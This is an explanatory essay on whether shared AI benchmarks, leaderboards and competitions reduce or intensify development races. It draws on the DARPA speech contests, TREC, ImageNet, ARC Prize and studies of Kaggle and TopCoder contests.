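# Whether Shared Benchmarks and Competitions Reduce or Intensify AI Development Races

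## What are shared benchmarks, and what would make a race more or less intense?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It is shared when rival groups all use it, so that anyone can compare their scores. Most of the field uses shared benchmarks. University groups report scores on them in papers, and companies do the same when they release a product. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that chief executives have recited their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders.

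It is hard to predict whether a shared benchmark will calm rivals or spur them on. Suppose two companies each fear that the other is ahead. Without a common test, they have only rumour and each other's advertising to go on. With a shared benchmark, both see the same scores, and each knows that the other has seen them. That ought to ease the race if fear of an unseen lead was driving it. But the scores also publicly rank one company above the other, and a higher rank can be worth money. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work in which leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption.

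The knowledge and the rivalry are also hard to pull apart. When researchers retested well-known image-recognition systems on fresh pictures, the Max Planck essay reports, the accuracy figures moved but the order of the systems mostly held. So the most dependable thing a benchmark of that kind tells its users is who is ahead of whom. (Rankings of language models on tests that combine many tasks are shakier. Adding a few weak models to the list can change the order at the top.)

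### A small contest

Suppose a museum wants a program that can name mushrooms from photographs. Its dataset is 10,000 photographs, each labelled with its species. The museum publishes 8,000 of them as training data, which teams may use however they like. It keeps the other 2,000 as test data, called a hidden test set because competitors can't see it. The metric, or scoring rule, is the percentage of test photographs that a program names correctly. Three teams, Amber, Cobalt and Jade, send in programs. The museum runs them and posts the results on a leaderboard, a public ranking by score. Adding a deadline, rules and a prize makes this a competition, or challenge.

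| Team | Training photographs | Leaderboard, week 1 | Leaderboard, week 10 | Final ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amber | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Cobalt | 88% | 79% | 84% | 80% |
| Jade | 99% | 71% | 72% | 71% |

Jade's program has more or less memorised the training photographs, so it does very well on them and very badly on everything else. This only becomes clear when the program is tested on the hidden photographs.

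The museum uses 1,000 of the hidden photographs for the leaderboard and saves the other 1,000 for the final ranking. Over ten weeks Cobalt submits 200 versions and keeps every change that raises its leaderboard score. Some of those changes happen to suit only the first 1,000 photographs, so Cobalt falls in the final ranking. *The Ladder* (2015) describes this two-part arrangement and the complaints that users of Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, posted on its forums about inflated leaderboard scores. A fall like Cobalt's is possible rather than typical. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a paper written at Kaggle, cites research in which the leaderboard predicted the final ranking remarkably well.

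The museum's arrangement is an instance of the common task framework, which the US defence research agency DARPA adopted in the 1980s. Every group gets the same training data and task, and a neutral party scores them on hidden data. The neutral party matters because a team that grades itself can report its luckiest run, and its rivals learn very little from that figure. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained one small neural network 1,000 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. All the runs fitted the training data about equally well. On a wider range of data, including points outside the training range, the error ran from about 29 to 185 and averaged about 67.

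Tests of general-purpose AI models usually lack one part of this framework, the common training data. Companies train on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and outsiders do not know exactly what those collections contain. They may include the test questions, which researchers call contamination. Sculley and colleagues would count a test as leaked from the moment someone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. Amber and Jade had the same 8,000 photographs, so Amber's lead must come from its method, its computing power or luck. Without common training data, a company's lead may also come from data that nobody else has.

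### Sharing scores, data and methods

Rivals can share three things: scores, which show who is ahead and by how much; data and tasks, which determine what everyone works on; and methods, which show how the leader did it. The museum has shared scores and data but not methods, so in week 1 Cobalt knows that it is three points behind Amber but not why.

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, makes a similar division in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He lists data sharing, code sharing and competitive challenges, and asks what goes wrong when a field has only two of them. He calls a challenge with shared data but little shared code a "Proprietary-Methods Challenge". His example is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings. Outsiders cannot examine why the winner of such a contest won, and if the finish was close, the reason may be chance. In clinical medicine,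 researchers publish their algorithms and results, but often cannot share data because privacy rules limit access to patient records. When data and code are open but there is no challenge, researchers have no agreed number to improve.

A leaderboard can therefore make scores public while methods stay secret. The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples or by trial. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind them, runs a competition and a separate leaderboard for commercial models. Competition entrants must publish their solutions before they receive official scores on the private test. The ARC Prize testing policy sets no such condition for commercial models. The foundation publishes their scores, costs and outputs, but the companies keep their training methods private.

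In July 2026 the company Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the interactive version, ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%. Everyone could see the jump. Anthropic had not explained it, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted, and outsiders were left guessing about targeted training. The holder of the old record, OpenAI, then published a score of 38.3% for the model that had officially scored 7.8%. It had switched on two settings in its own software that let the model keep its earlier reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. So even the shared part, the score, was open to dispute. (These figures aged fast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the standard set-up, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports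 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a provider-specific one.)

A team called the ARChitects won the ARC Prize competition in 2024 and published its method. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the next year's winner, NVARC, built on that entry and scored 24.03%, while the ARChitects came second with 16.53%. Publishing the method gave every team a better starting point, but it also helped a rival win the $25,000 first prize, leaving the ARChitects with $10,000. Whether a team minds helping a rival in this way depends on what it gets for being first.

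### What makes it a race

The museum in the earlier example could pay the teams in two ways. Suppose it pays $1,000 for every percentage point above 70. Amber finishes on 82% and collects $12,000, whatever Cobalt scores. If the museum instead pays $12,000 to only the top team, Amber still collects $12,000 if Cobalt finishes on 80%, but gets nothing if Cobalt finishes on 83%. The photographs, the leaderboard and Amber's own score are the same in both cases. But Amber could email its code to Cobalt without losing any money when teams are paid by the point, while doing so could lose it the $12,000 when there is a single prize.

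A development race is a situation in which developers gain from being ahead of rivals, beyond what they gain from the technology itself. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe a race in which the first company to develop the technology gets the largest reward, the second gets less, and the third less still. The paper also allows for perpetual races, in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody ever wins outright. In a smoother version that suits perpetual races, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm's profit at each moment rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's.

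Askell and colleagues give reasons to think that AI companies benefit from being first. A leader can keep its discoveries secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and buy up scarce hardware and talent. But they also concede that latecomers sometimes do better, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and its mistakes about the market. If that held for AI, the race would be weak or absent, no matter how many leaderboards there were. Most real payoffs depend only partly on beating rivals, since a company earns something from a useful product even when a rival has a better one.

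Fast progress is poor evidence for or against an intense race. Suppose Amber publishes its code on a Monday and by Friday all three teams score 85%. Scores can rise this fast because the teams have stopped repeating one another's work, even if nobody worked longer hours or cared about beating anyone. Donoho attributes much of machine learning's speed to this kind of borrowing, though he thinks competition over a public score also helps by holding people's attention. A field could therefore be very productive even if little is at stake in who comes first.

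When Cobalt reaches 84% on the leaderboard, Amber learns both that it has lost its place and that 84% appears to be possible. If Amber then works harder, it may feel threatened by the lost rank or encouraged by the higher score. The cleanest way to tell these motives apart is to change the reward for rank while keeping the information the same. Researchers can do this in an experiment, but the history of AI seldom offers such a comparison.

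### Four signs of intensity

Race intensity is how strongly rivalry pushes developers toward speed, secrecy or less care about safety. Nobody can measure it directly, but a more intense race should make developers work faster and harder, keep more of their work secret, pursue a narrower range of approaches, and take less care about safety.

Speed and effort are the easiest signs of a race to count, because hours worked, money spent, entries submitted and the gaps between product releases all leave records. They are also the most ambiguous, for the reasons just given. A burst of effort after a rival's announcement is stronger evidence of racing than a steady increase, and a release date brought forward to beat a competitor is stronger evidence than either.

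Secrecy can mean withholding a method, delaying a paper or keeping a whole model inside the company. Public scores capture only part of this secrecy because they cover only the systems that a developer has let others test. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI competition in which a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others only after a lag. A rival with a similar leaderboard score may therefore have a much more capable model in private. Secrecy can also have motives other than rivalry. A company may hold back a model because it is dangerous, and the museum hides 2,000 photographs to keep the contest fair.

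Narrowing is the tendency of a whole field to pursue the same score with similar methods. A team that tries something unusual will probably rank lower for a while, and if teams are rewarded for rank, few can take that risk. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends the common task framework but warns that communities using it have focused on a single accuracy measure at the expense of other desirable properties. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports the criticism that this focus stifles new and diverse ideas. Here too, the explanation may be harmless, since researchers also converge on an approach when it is better than the alternatives.

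Care about safety matters most and is the hardest to observe. For Askell and colleagues, it includes testing a system during development, studying its likely effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. They describe how rivalry can reduce this care. If one company spends less on safety and moves faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. A laboratory experiment can make the choice explicit. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly have to infer how much companies care about safety from what they publish about their testing and how long they wait before a release.

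The four signs need not move together. Companies can compete fiercely on research and still keep up their spending on safety, as Askell and colleagues point out. A benchmark can also improve one sign while worsening another. The ARC Prize competition counters secrecy through its open-source rule, and in 2026 it added milestone prizes for teams that published their methods while the contest was still running. The organisers also say that they want to accelerate the discovery of artificial general intelligence, so more speed is part of the purpose. They hope to counter narrowing by drawing more researchers into exploring new ideas. Yet 3,543 teams worked on one set of visual puzzles in 2026, according to the winning group's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, and that count doesn't show whether the range of approaches widened or shrank.

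The metric affects what the teams work on. The museum's scoring rule treats every error alike, so calling a deadly mushroom edible lowers a team's score no more than confusing two harmless ones. Amber could spend a month removing its most dangerous mistakes and gain almost nothing on the leaderboard, while Cobalt spent the same month on common species and moved up. If the museum made a deadly error count fifty times as much, the teams might work just as hard and guard their code just as closely, but they would put much of that effort into avoiding deadly errors.

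## How do shared datasets and tests spread knowledge among research groups?

In the early 1960s, several US laboratories were writing programs to read handwritten letters and digits. Each laboratory tested its program on its own samples, so nobody could tell whose method was best. Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and encoded the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman later offered to mail the set to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. Orr and Kang (2024) write in *AI as a Sport* that this was the first time researchers in the field could experiment separately and still make legitimate comparisons.

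Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but it recognised only 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky tried it on the shared set. When Bledsoe ran the method on that set himself, he trained it on characters from 40 writers and tested it on those from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data. The exchange therefore gave other groups a better way of testing as well as a common set of characters.

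The punch cards came with no deadline, prize or ranking, and Highleyman warned that they were too incomplete to be a formal standard. Orr and Kang describe a shift from this kind of collaboration to standardisation by the US government in the 1980s, and then to open competition in the 2000s, such as the Netflix Prize. But competition began before the 2000s, because grants already depended on the government tests of the 1980s.

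### Government contests in speech recognition

By the early 1980s speech recognition had a poor reputation with funders. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal in 1969 to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and most of the money had stopped. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a way to show funders what they were getting. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe the plan. Research groups would compete to transcribe recordings that they had not heard before, the group with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every entrant would have to share its methods. (Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Orr and Kang name Charles Wayne, also of DARPA, while Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, name Wayne and Fred Jelinek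 of IBM.)

Wayne ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's program followed rules about language that people had written. BBN Technologies, a research company, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that finds the most probable sequence of words for a sequence of sounds. BBN won by a small margin, which might have been luck. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical method won easily.

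Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but their value was still disputed in 1987. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry, recalled that linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Two rounds of scores on the same recordings settled the dispute after argument had failed to. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's authority and money with making the common task framework the norm in AI research and encouraging the field's move from hand-written rules to machine learning.

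DARPA's grant, like the museum's $12,000 prize, went to a single winner, but DARPA required entrants to disclose their methods, so the losing teams could learn how BBN had won. One researcher complained that the arrangement was like being in first grade again. But Orr and Kang report that some laboratories took part without DARPA funding, which suggests that they valued the comparison and the shared methods for their own sake. Raji and colleagues note that the common data also let researchers evaluate their experiments every hour, whereas they had previously updated their results about twice a year.

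### What the groups gained

A later programme, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), left a better record of who benefited and how. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started it in 1992 for systems that search through documents. The first TREC collection held about 750,000 documents, while the largest collection in common use until then had held about 12,000. NIST supplied the documents, a list of queries and judgments of which documents were relevant to each query. Research groups ran their systems, NIST organised the scoring, and the groups met at an annual workshop to discuss the results.

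The most obvious saving was in data collection. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, argue that few organisations would have built a test collection like TREC's for themselves, because they could not have captured its full value. Even a modest contest can be expensive. Richard, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Practical issues*, give the budget of a 2020 energy research contest with 300 participants. The organisers spent about 70,000 euros on data, 120,000 on engineering, 170,000 on scientific design and 30,000 on prizes, travel and a conference. If only 30 participants had each paid for equivalent data, they would have spent 2.1 million euros in total.

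Free data and free scoring also let in groups that could not otherwise afford to start. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) looks at who submits to the leaderboards of SWE-bench, a test in which programs repair faults in real software. It counts 52 entries from 24 companies, alongside entries from universities and individual developers, and small companies were often in front. In June 2025 the small company Refact.ai reached 74.4% on one version of the test, a little above Anthropic's 73.2%, while the much larger ByteDance reached 75.2%. (An entrant can build software around somebody else's AI model, which keeps costs down. A small company's high score may therefore owe a good deal to a large company's work.)

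Once results are comparable, a group can see which of its rivals' ideas are worth copying. Raji and colleagues give the example of face recognition. Before FERET, a US government programme that began in 1993, few developers had reported results on the same pictures, and nobody could make an informed choice between their algorithms.

Research groups that share datasets and tests can copy one another's methods quickly. TREC participants could read one another's papers at the workshop, and everyone else could read them about six months later. Participants also talked openly about where their systems had failed, which Rowe and colleagues call uncommon even among academics. One team measured its system's yearly improvements on the original 1992 collection and found that results rose by an average of 20% to 25% a year. IBM said that taking part in TREC had helped improve its products and services,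 according to NIST slides.

Rowe and colleagues estimate that every dollar spent on TREC brought researchers between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits. They asked researchers what TREC's resources were worth to them and compared the total with costs of about $30 million between 1991 and 2009. Only the higher figure extrapolates from the US organisations in the survey to the rest of the country. Both figures are uncertain because NIST commissioned the study, the estimates rest on 93 American respondents, and those respondents were valuing something they had received cheaply. On the other hand, neither figure counts the benefits to people who only use search engines.

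The survey's answers about use are easier to trust. Of the 93 respondents, 91 had used the test collections and 77 had attended a workshop. Among those users, 85% called the collections very important to their research, and 55% said the same of the workshops.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search. But he told Rowe and colleagues that it had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies in size.

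### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009, had a similar effect on image recognition, and much more money followed. Raji and colleagues report that it had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular collections of its day. Its makers could afford this because they paid online workers very little to label the images, which some of the makers later regretted. An annual contest ran from 2010 to 2017, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Entrants trained programs on about 1.3 million of the photographs, then used them to name the objects in new ones.

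AlexNet won the 2012 contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. It was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was almost the same as that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but AlexNet was far larger. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. AlexNet's makers could train such a large network because they used graphics cards, which were designed for video games. Andrew Ng and his students had shown in 2007 that these cards greatly speed up the training of neural networks.

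So rival teams could have bought the same cards, downloaded the same photographs and read about much the same design before the contest, but most had no strong reason to think the combination would beat the methods they already knew. Neural networks were known for being slow and fiddly to train, and had lost ground to support vector machines, a statistical method with firmer mathematical guarantees. A ten-point margin on a test that everyone in the field understood gave rival teams a reason that was hard to dismiss.

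Other researchers switched to neural networks within about a year. Koch and Peterson estimated how often AI papers used each of the main families of methods between 1993 and 2018. Use of neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while use of the other families stayed roughly level. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the new era, and notes that LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference that year for deep learning, the use of many-layered networks. Some of this switch would probably have happened without ImageNet, because neural networks were also doing well on other image datasets and on language tasks.

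The contest also helped companies see whom to hire. Facebook recruited Yann LeCun, the designer of LeNet, to start an AI laboratory in 2013. Google recruited Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's makers, and bought the research company DeepMind in 2014. Google was interested in AI before AlexNet, having founded its Google Brain laboratory in 2011, but the 2012 result gave every large technology company a reason to bid for the same few people. By 2022, according to Koch and Peterson, Google, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook) were together spending at least $20 billion a year on AI, compared with about $6 billion from the US government.

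Companies bid so much for people whose method anyone could read about because a published design leaves out a lot. Koch and Peterson describe training large networks as a matter of intuition and trial and error, with perhaps thousands of false starts, and few people had already been through this. Sharing the method made their experience more valuable, because many more organisations now wanted to use the method.

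The companies also continued to publish papers and release code for years, which kept academics working on questions that interested the companies and maintained the supply of trained graduates. They gave up little commercial advantage by sharing. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, explained that the commercial value in those years lay in large private datasets, while the models hardly differed. The companies therefore competed for people and data while sharing methods. That changed when the models became products. Koch and Peterson note that after GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its models.

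### Who sets the records, and on whose data

Most benchmarks do not change the field as ImageNet did. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected 1,688 benchmarks for images and language and found that many never came into wide use. Scores on a large fraction of the benchmarks soon approached the maximum, making it hard to distinguish good methods from better ones.

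Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from the website Papers With Code. They linked each result to its paper and grouped the researchers and institutions into communities, using more than joint authorship to connect them. Communities were more likely to improve on the record if they included different kinds of institution and kept working on a benchmark for a long time. Ott and colleagues add that the leading groups in that study were mostly American or Asian universities working with companies such as Google and Facebook.

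Institutions therefore cooperated a good deal while competing for public records. It is less clear that this cooperation produced the records. AI Watch's *AI research* (2021), a European Commission summary of the study, reports that communities containing a technology giant were more likely to beat the existing score. But such a company brings computing power and money as well as colleagues, and it can choose to work with universities that are already strong. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn that their results apply only to the benchmarks they selected.

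Researchers disagree about how much companies outperform universities. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) finds that industry teams produce more record-setting models for language and vision. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), which covers only language research, finds no clear difference in the number of record-setting papers, but does find one in how much the papers improved on earlier scores. It suggests that academics may be sticking to safer, well-established benchmarks.

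Academic research was also settling on fewer datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that machine-learning researchers' use of datasets became steadily more concentrated between 2015 and 2020. *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an AIhub interview with Koch, illustrates this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A value of 0 would mean that researchers use every dataset equally often, and a value close to 1 that nearly all of them use the same one. Orr and Kang also cite the finding that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from a different domain.

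Companies are writing more of the tests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) listed the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Industry employed 43.9% of the people who wrote those benchmarks, and academia employed 39.0%. For the benchmarks released in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%.

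Baack and colleagues also found that 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in the announcements of only one developer. This is compatible with the finding that dataset use is becoming concentrated, because that finding concerns research papers up to 2020, whereas Baack and colleagues studied product announcements five years later. An academic usually has to report a score on the standard test to get a paper accepted, while a company can choose the tests that suit its product. Rivals learn little from a score on a test they don't use, so the spread of knowledge depends on the minority of benchmarks that several developers share.

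### The cost of a common target

When research groups share a test, a poor choice of test affects them all. Raji and colleagues think that a common task works well when it is specific and useful, such as transcribing speech. They object to treating benchmarks as measures of general ability, as researchers do with ImageNet for vision and GLUE, a set of language tasks, for understanding English. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to contain everything in the world but has only an arbitrary set of rooms, including a Carrot Room. The tasks in such benchmarks tend to be whatever was convenient to collect, and a high score is weak evidence of the general ability they are supposed to measure. Raji and colleagues also quote an earlier criticism by the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that machine-learning researchers had competed for years to classify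 irises and mushrooms without any visible effect on botany or mycology.

Koch and Peterson argue more broadly that benchmarks helped turn AI into a monoculture. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods were about equally accurate, and researchers cared about more than accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that could learn from little data. Later papers mostly replaced the curve with a table of accuracy scores. If a high score is the surest way to publish, the safest career choice is to improve the current best method slightly. Large neural networks were the best method, and researchers could improve them by adding data and computing power, though this used more energy and made the networks' answers harder to explain.

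The publication figures support part of this argument. Other methods lost their share of a fast-growing field, but the amount of work on them stayed roughly level, so researchers had not abandoned them. Koch and Peterson also say that benchmarks were only one cause. Graphics cards suited neural networks far better than the alternatives, and the companies that now paid for much of the research owned huge datasets and were reluctant to pursue risky ideas. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance, because some improvement was guaranteed. This would have been true even without a leaderboard. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other, which is easier to defend than the claim that benchmarks caused the narrowing.

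There is a good case that the benefits of convergence outweighed its drawbacks. Koch and Peterson themselves credit it with enormously rapid progress, and concede that it may have brought the field closer to its original goal of general AI than decades of free exploration had. LeCun compared keeping methods for their tidy theory, when others work better in practice, to looking for lost keys under a street light. On this view, researchers moved to deep learning because it worked, and shared tests kept them from spending another decade on weaker methods.

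Benchmarks have also helped unfashionable ideas gain acceptance. Many linguists ridiculed hidden Markov models before 1987, and neural networks had a similar reputation before 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a lot of stigma, and that the field might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks such as ImageNet. A panel of experts judging proposals by reputation could easily have rejected both methods.

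This defence works best when the winning margin is large. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning papers should be judged by their ideas, cites evidence that the ranking of two methods can depend on which test set researchers choose, and that random variation between training runs can be bigger than the reported improvement. BBN's narrow win in 1987 could be doubted on these grounds until the second contest. If researchers had all switched methods after the first one, they might have been acting on a chance result.

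Researchers also have to keep working on a neglected method until it can win. Suppose Amber's mushroom program scores 82% and gains a point a month, while Jade tries an unusual method that scores 60% but gains five points a month. Jade will overtake Amber in the sixth month. If the museum awards its grant after three months, Amber wins by 85% to 75%, and Jade would have done better to copy Amber. The 2012 contest could show that neural networks worked better only because Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and a few others had kept working on them through the years when they were behind and most of the field preferred something else.

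## Does a public ranking make competitors work harder or take more risks?

In theory, a public ranking could raise or lower the total amount of work, because some competitors learn from it that they have little chance and others learn that they need to do more. Many competitors who are behind give up, though Hinton and LeCun kept working on neural networks for years while other methods were ahead.

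Suppose the museum hides the leaderboard during the mushroom contest. Jade scores 72%, doesn't know how the others are doing, and keeps sending in new versions. Amber scores 82%, thinks this will probably win, and stops. If the museum then reveals the leaderboard, Jade sees that it is twelve points behind Cobalt and quits, while Amber sees that Cobalt has overtaken it and goes back to work. Whether revealing the leaderboard brings in more entries depends on how many teams are like Jade and how many are like Amber.

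A leader may also work harder because others can see what it has done. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) analyses contests in which people act at different times and the organiser chooses how often to reveal their efforts. With more disclosure, early competitors work harder because a large early effort discourages those who come later. Total effort rises even though the latecomers do less, so a ranking can make a contest more intense while discouraging some competitors.

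### Fifty-seven Kaggle contests

*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2021) studied 57 Kaggle contests. The prizes averaged about $30,000, and the average contest attracted 894 teams. All of them had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall had to use a model to estimate what would have happened without one.

In the model, a team that has just finished a submission makes another if the improvement in its chance of winning is worth the cost, and otherwise quits. With a leaderboard, the team considers its rivals' scores and the time left. Without one, it knows only its own scores and stops once its best score passes a threshold. Lemus and Marshall used the contest records to estimate how quickly teams worked, how widely their scores varied and how much a submission cost them (about $171 on average). They then calculated how the same teams would have behaved if Kaggle had hidden the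 leaderboard.

On average, the leaderboard increased the number of submissions by 21% and the top score by 1.7%. Strong teams did most of the extra work. Weaker teams seem to have submitted less, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change at all. (Even the weaker teams were fairly good. The model covers only the top quarter of entrants, because many of the others were probably not trying to win.)

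The raw records, which don't depend on the model, show a similar split. In the period after a team noticeably raised the top score, submissions from the whole field fell by about 2%, while teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more.

The leaderboard had a larger effect when submissions were expensive relative to the prize. A team that can't see its rivals' scores has to guess whether another attempt is worth the money, and when a wrong guess is costly, it tends to stop too early. The effect was also larger when the strong teams' scores varied a lot. The lead changes often in those contests, so trailing teams have more reason to continue. But the model implies that the leaderboard lowered the top score in about a fifth of the contests.

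Lemus and Marshall also estimate that in most of the contests, the teams' combined costs exceeded the prize. Competitors often overspend like this when only a few can win, so the leaderboard can't be the only cause. But an organiser who adds a leaderboard to such a contest encourages teams that together already spend more than they can get back.

To test the model, Lemus and Marshall ran an experiment with 220 students at the University of Illinois, divided into 44 contests of five people. Each contest lasted ten days and offered a $50 gift card for the best answer to a simple prediction problem. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. Those contests received about 39 submissions each, compared with about 8 for the others, and had higher top scores.

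Much of this difference probably comes from the lack of feedback rather than the lack of a ranking. In the contests without a leaderboard, students got no feedback, not even their own scores. Someone who doesn't know whether a new version is better than the last one has little reason to submit another. The 21% figure is a better guide to the effect of seeing rivals' scores, because the teams in the model know their own scores either way. But it depends on the model's assumptions, including that a leaderboard doesn't change how many teams enter. The trial gives that assumption some support, since about as many students took part without a leaderboard as with one.

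### A contest in which the leaderboard reduces effort

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, avoided the problem with the Illinois trial by showing all participants their own scores. In their game, two players each start with $10. In each of ten periods, a player can pay $1 to draw a random score, which averages 8. The player with the highest single score at the end wins $10. In one version players see only their own scores, and in the other they also see the highest score so far, so they know who is leading.

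Let *q* be the chance that a new draw in the last period beats the top score. If the leader does nothing, a follower who draws wins $10 with probability *q*, for an average gain of 10*q* − 1 dollars. Drawing is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is above 10%, which requires a top score below about 18.4.

The leader has less to gain from drawing, because it already holds the winning score. If only the follower draws, the leader wins with probability 1 − *q*. If the leader draws too, its chance of winning rises by *q*²/2, the chance that both draws beat the old score and the leader's is higher. That increase is worth the $1 cost only if *q* is above about 45%, which means a top score below about 6.4. When the top score is between 6.4 and 18.4, only the follower draws. Above 18.4, both players stop.

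If neither player can see the top score and both play sensibly, each keeps drawing until its own best score passes about 12.2. A player with a score of 8 will therefore keep paying for draws even when it is already ahead, or when its rival has 25 and is almost certain to win. A leaderboard would prevent this wasted spending. It can also increase effort, because a player with 13 would normally stop but may continue after seeing that its rival has 15. The savings are larger in a ten-period contest, where the theory predicts 6.3 draws per contest with a leaderboard and 8.4 without.

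The experiment's results mostly matched the theory. When 96 students at Purdue University played both versions, they made 7.54 draws per contest with the leaderboard and 8.50 without it. Winning scores were also lower with the leaderboard. Hudja and colleagues then recruited another 172 students to play in groups of four for a $30 prize, and the leaderboard reduced draws from 18.83 to 14.93. Followers worked harder than leaders, as the theory predicts. In the last period of the two-player game, when the top score was 15 or less, followers drew 63% of the time and leaders 20%.

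These results are compatible with the increase on Kaggle. Hudja and colleagues chose a prize, a cost and a length for which their theory predicts a fall in effort, so the experiment shows that a leaderboard can reduce effort but not how often it does. The same theory predicts that a leaderboard increases effort if the contest is long enough for followers to catch up. The Kaggle contests were much closer to that case than the experiment, which offered ten chances to draw a number. They lasted 82 days on average, and the more serious teams made about 40 submissions each.

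### Who responds to rivals

The stronger teams did most of the extra work on Kaggle, and programming contests show a similar division by skill. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 people in 755 contests that the company TopCoder ran between 2005 and 2007. Contestants were randomly assigned to virtual rooms of 15 to 20 people and had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The top two in each room won money. Because room size was also more or less random, the researchers could estimate how facing more rivals changed people's scores.

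With more rivals, the weakest programmers scored about the same, those in the middle scored worse, and the very best scored better. More than 95% of the observations came from people below the skill level at which extra rivals began to raise scores. Boudreau and colleagues had expected this pattern from contest theory. One more rival hardly matters to someone who was going to lose anyway. For a middling programmer, it lowers the chance of a prize and so gives them less reason to work hard. The best programmers usually win comfortably, and they can do a little more to protect their lead.

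TopCoder showed a live scoreboard in every room, so the study measures the effect of adding rivals, not the effect of a public ranking. It is still relevant to shared benchmarks because free data and scoring let more groups enter. If AI researchers respond as these programmers did, most existing entrants will perform slightly worse when newcomers arrive, and the leaders will pull further ahead.

The effect also depends on who the rivals are. In *When Rivalry Backfires*, Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2025) studied 16,846 people in software contests and found that they performed better, on average, when chance placed them among competitors they had a history of rivalry with. Again, the more skilled programmers benefited and the less skilled did worse. But people at risk of losing status performed worse against their rivals. A ranking that makes a possible fall more visible could therefore make some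 strong competitors near the top perform worse.

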